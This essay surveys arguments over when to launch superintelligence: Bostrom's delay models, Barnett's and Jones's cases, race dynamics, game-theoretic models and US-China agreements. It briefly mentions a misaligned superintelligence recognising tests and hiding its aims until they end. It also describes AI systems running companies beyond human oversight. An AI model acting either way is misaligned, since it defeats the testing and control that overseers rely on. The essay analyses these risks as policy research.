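In a second model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as it removes more risk than a person's chance of dying in that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. If the risk today is p0 and safety research removes a share g of it each year, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

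A result of zero or less means that people should launch immediately. Bostrom's formula gives these delays:

| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if risk is now 20% | Delay if risk is now 50% | Delay if risk is now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
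| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The argument supports the longest delays when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is slow and soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. Some of the launches it supports would be extraordinarily dangerous, such as one with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

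The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant risk of death that leaves people 40 more years on average, which is 2.5% a year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Most people alive today will die later, when they are older. With a death rate of 0.75% and safety research that removes 10% of the risk from AI each year, waiting would be worthwhile at any AI risk above about 6%, rather than 19%.

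Bostrom then adds three complications. Their effects are easiest to see in the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, for which the best delay is 9.4 years:

- **Discounting.** People may care less about years in the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the best delay rises to 11.3 years, because the centuries that superintelligence might add are worth less.
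- **Better lives.** If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Further improvements matter less and less. Even if life became infinitely good, people should still wait 3.6 years to improve their chance of living to see it.
- **Risk aversion.** Few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. Bostrom allows for this with a standard formula in which each extra year is worth less than the last. With his middle setting, the delay goes back up to a little over eight years.

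### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once they have one, they can test it in confinement, adjust it and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then several years at roughly the old pace. After that, only the hardest problems would remain.

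For many of the risk levels and rates of progress that Bostrom tries, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years between finishing the system and deploying it widely. It can also be worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach this productive period sooner. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the technology would normally be ready in five years, but the best launch date comes after only 1.3 years.

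The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In another model, they repeatedly test a new system without knowing which of seven possible levels its risk is, from 1% to 99%. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. If all seven levels are equally likely at first, the average risk is 50%, and a single passed test lowers it to about 20%. People launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing.

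Tests would be less informative if a dangerous system could recognise them and behave well until they ended. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) points to growing evidence that today's models are beginning to understand their own situation, an understanding that might lead a misaligned superintelligence to hide its aims.

The plan also requires someone who can stop at the harbor. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. Racing there could make it harder to stop, because the companies would arrive close together. If AI were improving itself by then, it might also change fastest during the weeks they needed to test it.

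### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's models assume that people can choose the launch date, though he writes that nobody has that control. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. Badly written rules could produce paperwork without reducing the danger. Development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, and an exemption for national security would shift it from civilian laboratories to the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.

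A pause could also create new risks. If chips and algorithms kept improving while a ban stopped anyone from training large models, AI might advance suddenly when the ban ended, and society would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require controls that pushed governments towards totalitarianism.

Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. The people in charge of the launch might always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By the time they were old, others with the same reasons would have replaced them.

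Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these failures is, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good, but it does give reasons to prefer some pauses to others. For example, the United States and China could avoid several of the dangers of an open-ended ban by agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom also acknowledges that failed campaigns for a pause might do some good, such as attracting money for safety research. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

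### What a loss of power does to the calculation

Bostrom's models count deaths but not the loss of human control. The quality q offers a way to include it, although he does not use it for this purpose. Suppose that a superintelligence keeps people healthy but makes all the important decisions, and that people find this life half as good as their present one. The limits on the acceptable risk of death then become:

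| Life expectancy after launch | Life as good as now | Life half as good | Life as good as now, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | Launching never pays | 15% |
| 200 years | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 94% | 44% |

If people could expect to live 1,400 years after the launch, launching at a 10% risk of death would raise their total years multiplied by quality of life, even if subordination made life only a thirtieth as good as now. Most people would refuse that offer, which suggests that this measure does not capture what they care about. If they could expect only 60 years, a launch that made life half as good would not be worthwhile by the same measure, even if it were perfectly safe.

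Discounting future years changes the result even more. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3%, it is not worth trading the present life for one half as good, even if the new life lasts 1,400 years and the launch carries no risk. A subordinate life would have to be at least 56% as good as life today. So the case for accepting subordination depends on both extreme life extension and people caring about the distant centuries of their lives nearly as much as about the next few years.

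People without power might also not get their 1,400 years, because they would depend on the AI systems, or on whoever controlled them, to keep providing treatment for that long. If there were a 1% chance each year that the treatment ended and people died, average life expectancy would fall to 93 years and the limit to 57%.

Bostrom also assumes that life after a successful launch has positive value, which leaves out fates worse than death. Medicine that prolonged good lives would also prolong terrible ones. If a failed launch trapped people for 1,400 years in lives as bad as present lives are good, the limit would be about 49%.

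### Matthew Barnett's case for people alive today

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further than Bostrom and argues that AI should develop faster. He says that nobody would support a ruinous war because someone calculated that it would bring benefits over the next billion years, and that experts cannot even agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. He concludes that people should judge AI, as they judge other choices, by its effects over the coming decades, which they can at least partly foresee. The main effects he expects are better medicine, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products for billions of people.

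He also points out that warnings of extinction usually assume an immensely capable AI. If it could invent molecular technology advanced enough to kill everyone, somebody could use the same technology to cure ageing. This is a fair point about what AI could do, but it does not make the two outcomes equally likely. One successful attack may be enough to kill people, while a cure has to work safely in billions of different bodies.

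Barnett does not oppose every delay. He would accept a delay of one year if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would reject ten years for a single point. Both judgements hold up on his own terms. With 8.3 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 83 million expected deaths:

| Proposed delay | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
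|---|---|---|
| 1 year, for 10 points less risk | 62 million | 830 million |
| 10 years, for 1 point less risk | 620 million | 83 million |

Barnett's figure of nearly a billion deaths in a decade is higher than the present death rate implies, but the second trade is bad with either figure. A year of delay saves as many lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, so a year that reduced the risk from 10% to 9% would save more lives than it lost.

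Even 0.75 points is too favorable to the case for speed, because it assumes that AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. If AI prevented one death in ten, 0.075 points would be enough to justify a year's delay. The threshold also depends on how long the people saved would live. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 40 from the average person, the threshold would be about 0.19 points.

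Barnett's support for speed therefore depends on his factual beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them and corrected the faults. Someone who shares his values but expects a year's delay for safety research to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point should support the delay.

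### Money is a weaker reason than medicine

Barnett values prosperity as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction each would justify. In his first model, AI grows the economy by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra money. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because a 1% risk of losing that year then cancels out the 10% growth.

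How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to people. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57% more income and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI carried a risk of 2% a year instead of 1%, they should never start under either assumption.

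In his second model, people take the whole risk at once and AI may also improve health. The largest risks worth taking are:

| What AI delivers | Extra income loses value fairly fast | Extra income loses value very fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half as many deaths | 29% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds little because people can enjoy only so much of it. Longer life avoids this problem because Jones measures it in the same units as the risk of death. The halved death rate he considers would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, far short of Bostrom's 1,400, but it still justifies a risk of more than one in four. The humanitarian case for taking large risks therefore depends on medical advances, since 10% growth alone justifies only a small risk.

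These models are easy to get wrong. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to calculate when a pause would be worthwhile. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code behind his table of pauses, and the corrected version showed that pausing was sometimes best after all.

### Once future people count

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the classic argument against speed, begins by calculating how much is lost through delay if possible future people matter as much as living ones. On a cautious estimate, our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ humans at a time, so each second of delay in settling it means that more than ten trillion people never live.

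This is a weaker reason to hurry than it sounds, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and people today could change the date of settlement only by years or decades. If humanity dies out first, everything is lost. Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only the deaths of living people count, as in Barnett's comparison, one point is worth a delay of about 16 months.

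The two papers are consistent. *Astronomical Waste* already says that someone with a person-affecting view should emphasize speed more, because living people need advanced medicine before they die of old age. The disagreement about timing is therefore largely about whether people who do not yet exist count morally.

Barnett has two replies to the 2003 argument. He doubts that anyone can predict how a decision today will affect the universe in a billion years. He also thinks that Bostrom's reasoning applies to an asteroid but not to AI. An asteroid might leave a dead planet, but AI systems that killed humanity would still be there and could settle the galaxies in our place. He therefore does not count replacement by AI as an astronomical loss, although it would be a disaster for the eight billion people who would die.

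The first reply is weaker for extinction than for most policies. It is hard to predict what a new housing law will lead to in a century, but if humans die out in 2035, there will be no humans in 2135. The second reply depends on the successionists' claim that a civilisation of machines would be worth having. Barnett adds that a delay would have to make the far future permanently better, not just postpone a world run by AI. That is a reasonable requirement, but a delay that prevented extinction would meet it for anyone who values human descendants.

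The case for caution can also be made without astronomical numbers of future people. If the count included 10 billion more people born this century, lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.34 percentage points would be enough to justify a year of delay, less than half the reduction that Barnett's count requires.

### Whether people would agree to the gamble

Living people also care about things other than how long they live, such as whether humanity continues. Häggström expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is plausible.

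Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This does not cover the wish for humanity to continue. Defenders of his approach reply that people do not act as if they cared much about distant generations, since they have fewer children than before and governments spend far more on present citizens. But a person who chooses to have one child or none can still be horrified at the idea that nobody will ever have children again.

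When a patient dies in surgery, his family and country live on, but a failed AI launch would leave nobody alive. The surgery analogy obscures this difference. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 10% chance of killing everyone counts the same as a certainty of killing a tenth of the population. Jones makes the same assumption but notes that many people would treat the two differently, which could justify more caution.

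A patient also consents to his own operation. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. An accelerationist can answer that nobody asked the dying to consent to a delay either. Someone with months to live might gladly take the risk, and a ban would take that choice away. Whether governments allow superintelligence or delay it, they will impose a danger on people who did not accept it, which makes a vote more important but doesn't settle which choice is right.

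The old and the young would have good reasons to vote differently. Suppose again that safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year. A seriously ill person with a one-in-eight chance of dying in any given year would live longer on average by launching whenever the risk is below about 54%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone. She gains nothing from launching before she begins to age, so she should wait while the danger keeps falling.

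Bostrom thinks this conflict favours speed, because many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, and the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. One could object that people over seventy have already had a full life. Bostrom answers that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

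His argument about the poor requires that they receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would still rise to 176 years and the limit would be 77%, but the other nine would have risked their lives for treatments that only others received. A loss of power therefore matters even to someone who cares only about survival, because if governments and companies no longer needed most people, those people would have little means of insisting on a share.

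### How large and how soon the benefits would be

In Bostrom's main models, the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as a superintelligence is launched successfully. Yet he expects AI just short of superintelligence to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A superintelligence might design better drugs and predict their effects more accurately, but doctors would still have to find out whether a treatment for ageing remained safe over decades.

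Slow progress alone weakens the argument less than one might expect. If death rates stayed the same for ten years after the launch and then fell as Bostrom assumes, the limit would drop only from 97% to 96%, because the survivors would still have more than a thousand years ahead of them. At a 3% discount rate, it would drop from 44% to 31%. Barnett's comparison would also change little, because delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

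The size of the benefit matters far more, and there is much less evidence about it. Bostrom derives the 1,400 years from the death rate of young adults, not from research showing that a treatment could keep older people at that rate. An AI that cured most cancers but could not stop ageing would be a great achievement, but it would leave people much closer to the 60-year row of the table than to the 1,400-year row.

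Other medical research might also achieve the goal first, fully or in part. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without it, because most people alive today could still expect to live until the launch. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away, but he does not estimate its probability. That probability matters because a good chance of slowing ageing by other means would weaken the claim that people must choose between superintelligence and an early death.

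Specialised AI for biology might provide some of the cures without the dangers of a general superintelligence. Barnett doubts that it would be enough. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because hospitals could not use them until other industries had learned to make liquid helium on a large scale. He expects cures for ageing to need the same kind of broad progress, which only general-purpose AI could speed up. But if he is right, superintelligence would have to build factories, supply chains and clinics as well as discover the drugs, and many of the people whom faster AI is meant to save would die before it finished.

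## The argument that AI cannot be stopped and a rival would build it first

Bostrom's calculations assume people can choose when to launch superintelligence. But many people who want faster AI think it will arrive whatever anyone does, so a company or country that holds back only lets somebody else build it first.

This argument combines a forecast that nobody can prevent superintelligence with advice to hurry. The advice does not follow from the forecast alone, because someone can believe superintelligence is coming and still want it to come as late as possible.

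### Why a ban might fail

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that if a singularity can happen, it will. He expected research to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a country that outlawed such advances would guarantee that someone else got them first.

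This argument is convincing for most advances in AI, but less so for the last one, superintelligence. Vinge also believed that nobody could control a superhuman machine. A government that agreed with him would gain nothing by building one, since the machine would not serve it. Competition pushes governments towards superintelligence only if they expect to control it, or think that a rival might control it.

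Smith is slightly more hopeful than Vinge. Writing in Noahpinion in November 2026, he says governments could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he does not believe they could halt it. If an intelligence explosion starts at some level of ability, slowing progress will only delay it by a few years. He suggests people could spend the extra time with their loved ones and in new restaurants. He also has doubts about alignment research, because once an explosion began, the superintelligent AI would take over that research and decide its own alignment.

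Smith concludes that pacing is the wrong thing to argue about, and he does not tell anyone to hurry. If slowing down by a few years would make little difference, so would speeding up by a few years. He may also be too pessimistic about alignment research. People will have trained the AI that takes over this research, so what they learn beforehand could affect that AI's goals.

### What a rival's lead could mean

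The national version of the argument concerns which country builds advanced AI first. In September 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Business Today reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

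David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, makes a different objection. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that he thinks companies can slow down without anyone's approval. He suspects that those asking for government intervention want protection from competitors.

The best support for the national argument is that a small lead could become a permanent one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

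*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI progresses from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. A country that stayed six months behind the leader would have made only about 29% of that progress when the leader finished. By then the leader might be able to disable the other country's data centres or design weapons that country could not counter. If the leader were a dictatorship, it might be able to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad.

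However, a lead in AI does not always last. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled two competing economies to find out when a temporary lead becomes a lasting limit on what the rival can do. It warns governments not to overreact to leads that will fade or underestimate those that will last.

Some people in China also fear that America will build superintelligence first. Hindustan Times describes a widely shared post, supposedly by an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, that compares Anthropic building superintelligence to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

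### How two developers can race when both would rather slow down

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* contains a simple model that shows how this can happen. Suppose that a developer, which could be a company or a country, gains 10 points if it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. The loser then loses 10. If the winner loses control, both lose 90. If neither builds, nothing changes, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. On average, one of the developers can expect:

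| What the developers do | If the risk of losing control is 5% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| It pauses and the rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |

At a risk of 5%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore build and expect to lose 4.5 points each, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting the rival does not solve it, because a developer certain that the rival would pause would still gain by building.

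At a risk of 20%, a developer should still build if the rival builds. But if the rival pauses, the developer loses 10 points by building and nothing by pausing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A joint pause can then last without any punishment for cheating, as long as each side trusts the other to keep to it. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk reaches 10%.

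The greater the danger, the less a developer needs to trust its rival before pausing. At a risk of 20%, a developer should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. At 12%, that threshold rises to 81%. It also rises if losing the race is worse. If losing lowered the developer's payoff by 30 points instead of 10, the threshold at a 20% risk would be 62%. A joint pause would still be possible, but harder to reach.

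Hunter Ash, who says he is about as far from an AI safety advocate as possible, thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. A country can keep nuclear weapons without firing them and can fire back if attacked, but it could not respond to a rival's superintelligence by quickly building its own. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks losing control would be less bad than winning would be good.

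Some leaders might think winning the race is worth the risk. One reader of the essay pointed out that someone who builds superintelligence quickly might escape death from old age. If that made winning worth 90 points, building alone would be worthwhile at any risk up to 50%. The humanitarian hope for longer lives could therefore make the race harder to stop.

### What the economic models of 2026 find

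In the table, each developer chooses only once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with these remarks and ask why coordination is difficult. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology until it decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. Every advance also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever, and this danger disappears once both have stopped.

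If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where another step would be too dangerous even if its rival stood still. A firm can stop there because it knows its rival will notice and stop too. If firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, it is also possible that neither ever stops and disaster becomes certain.

Distrust between firms does more damage than delays in learning whether a rival has stopped. Suppose the technology is so dangerous that both firms would like to stop immediately, but each suspects that the other is a fanatic who never will. If the suspicion is strong enough, every possible outcome in the model is a race that ends in disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to learn quickly whether its rival has stopped may keep racing until it has proof.

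These results would change if the danger remained after the firms stopped. Firms would then respond to how fast the risk was growing, so a severe but steady risk would not restrain them. They might even race longer in a more dangerous world, because they would have less of a future to protect.

Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms pause development and resume it. It assumes that disaster threatens only when AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady speed. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, perpetual racing is no longer stable, and the firms can hold AI to the speed of safety research. If it is moderate, both racing and restraint are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

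One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. Two evenly matched firms would earn 16% more over time by keeping pace with safety research than by racing. But a firm with a small lead that slowed down while its rival kept racing would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to keep the race going. Restraint is harder to maintain when companies keep their best models secret, because a firm that cheats can build up a larger lead before anyone reacts.

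*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In its model, adding firms increases both speed and the danger of catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to harm them on average. Dziuda explained to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

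In their model, several measures could make the race safer. One firm could credibly commit to going slower, which should lead its rivals to slow down too. A public project could put safety first. Governments could also limit the number of firms and give the remaining ones more resources, some of which could go to safety.

This partly answers Sacks. A company may want a rule that binds everyone because it would lose the race if it slowed down alone. That motive is self-interested, but it doesn't involve trying to cheat competitors. Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because a policy that reduced the number of firms would be very profitable for those that remained.

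*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all human scientists. They get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that would be best for the companies themselves stretches this to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. One company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. These figures illustrate the argument but do not prove it, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and sets the strength of the rivalry to fit them.

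The companies have not adopted such a rule. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects audits to reduce the danger somewhat but not to slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

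All these models probably make cooperation between countries look easier than it is, because a government may fear conquest if it loses a race, which is worse than the lost profits a company faces.

### From "it will come" to "speed it up"

Even if AI cannot be stopped, delaying it would give people more time to prepare. Vinge himself thought that people could still make an inevitable singularity less harmful by choosing its initial conditions. "We are the initiators," he wrote, comparing the singularity to an avalanche that a small push can start, though he admitted that people might not know which push was the right one.

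The most extreme form of the argument also defeats itself, because if nothing anyone does makes a difference, neither does hurrying. In the national version, superintelligence is certain to arrive but the winner is still undecided, so a country has a reason to hurry. It still has to weigh the benefit of winning against the danger that whoever wins will lose control of the superintelligence.

Suppose that a crash programme would raise a country's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and that the winner currently has a 10% risk of losing control. Given the values in the table, the programme is worthwhile only if it raises that risk by less than two percentage points. If losing to the rival were as bad as everyone losing control, an increase of up to 15 points would be acceptable.

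A supporter of racing therefore has to believe either that racing adds very little danger or that life under a rival's AI would be almost as bad as an AI catastrophe. The second belief is hard to defend, because a defeated country might recover, or its people might live tolerably under foreign power, whereas extinction is permanent. Even so, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

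Racing may also help the rival. In Gan's scenario for two countries, the one that is behind initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so when the leader speeds up, the follower does too. When the leader pauses, the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up, and it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. The 81% follows from the scenario's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. But some copying does seem to happen. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of secretly sending their users' questions to its models and training their own models on the answers.

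Finally, believing that the race is inevitable can make it inevitable. In the table, if both countries face a 20% risk and each thinks the other is more than 56% likely to build, both will build. Each will then think its suspicion was correct, even if both would have paused with a little more trust in each other.

China and the United States already suspect each other's intentions on AI. In News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University says that many Chinese scholars regard American talk about safety as a trap to slow China down, and point out that Trump has loosened restrictions on AI at home. Many American officials and scholars believe that China is secretly racing towards superintelligence, although Beijing has said little publicly about such a goal. Bessent's statement that China will not pause gives Chinese leaders a reason to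 continue.

If both countries thought the risk was only 5%, they would build the AI even if they trusted each other completely. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore do as much for an agreement as building trust between them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have made some agreements about AI, but none that limits how fast either develops it. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never said this before.

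Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Their governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want the two countries to open up their AI work to each other.

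They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its written summary, the Chinese government promised greater cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most specific promise comes from a CNBC interview in which Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Xi said more broadly that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

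TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the military promise would work or who would check it. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major military operation, and whether an officer who approves a machine's plan in a few seconds is really involved. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with the competition over AI.

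These contacts show that the two governments can talk about AI during a bitter dispute over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. But each side gives up far less by promising to keep humans involved than it would by agreeing to a pause.

### How large the lead is and whether anyone could check a pause

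Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and that some people said two. He cited no measurement. The lead in Gan's scenario is six months, which is also a judgement. Comparing released models would not establish the size of the lead, because companies may have better ones they have not released.

If the United States is a year or more ahead, it can proceed with some caution without falling behind, which weakens the case for hurrying. A lead of only a few months would make pausing alone riskier, but it would also make an agreement with China more valuable.

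Chips matter as much as models. Bessent said that China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind but with equal computing power catches up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. America's advantage in chips would therefore give it more time to respond if China broke an agreement.

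Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement would be unstable because either side could break out of it and race to superintelligence. He points to the disappointing record of climate treaties. But rivals have sometimes kept to agreements whose terms they could check. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arms, and nearly every country helped phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

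Large training runs require many advanced chips, which inspectors could count. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments start tracking chips now and tell each other where their largest data centres are, so that they could enforce restraint if they ever decided it was needed. Another proposal is to attach a monitoring device to every AI training chip. Hindustan Times notes that this would take time to set up and would give countries a reason to hide chips.

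A pause would also become harder to maintain as it went on. Even if both countries stopped improving their models, they would keep adding computing power, so a cheater could catch up with the most advanced existing models more and more quickly. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. Each country would therefore need increasingly strict monitoring to deter the other, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to one. Gan assumes these costs, and no country has yet tried to monitor a pause in AI development.

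## Whether people should hand control to AI if life under it were good

Losing control of superintelligence might turn out well, although governments racing to build it fear that outcome, as well as control by a rival. Suppose that AI systems run the economy, write the laws and settle disputes, and do so more fairly and competently than any human government has. Nobody is poor, few people are ill, and everyone can spend the day as they like. Humans no longer decide anything important, though they have not given way to the machine successors that successionists want.

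If life under AI control were good, people who objected to it could not point to hunger or cruelty, so they would have to explain what was missing. In autumn 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over whether some of them wanted a handover, meaning a deliberate or accepted transfer of society's important decisions from people to AI systems.

### Dean Ball's "silent consensus"

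Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, adapted OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October 2026. In it, he speaks for himself, not the company. He thinks the technology industry has plenty of visions of future machines, from flying cars to nuclear fusion, but lacks a positive vision of future institutions. The vision he hears most often, usually in whispers, is that humans will lose their primacy in the world. He calls this expectation the silent consensus.

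His main example is a company that can do almost everything without people. Its AI systems make discoveries, negotiate contracts, invest the money and manufacture the products. They do this better than humans, even humans who use AI, so a manager who reviews their decisions only slows the company down. The owners therefore have a strong reason to let the AI systems run the company without oversight. If this happens throughout the world economy, people lose control of commerce, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

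Nobody in the example wants this to happen, which makes it a case of gradual disempowerment. Ball says nobody knows what would follow. Machines that valued humans highly might share their wealth, or a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else.

The example explains why owners would stop managing their companies, but not why voters would have to stop governing. A parliament could require every company to keep people with the power to dismiss its AI managers. That would slow the companies somewhat, and a country that adopted the rule alone might lose business to others, so Ball's mechanism would still put pressure on governments.

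Ball does not welcome the outcome. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he told his audience that humans should stay in control of civilisation because they built it. In his view, AI systems might join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism". However, it is unclear why building something should entitle the builders' descendants to run it for ever. A stronger argument is that people should govern themselves because the decisions are about their own lives.

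### The dispute over a handover

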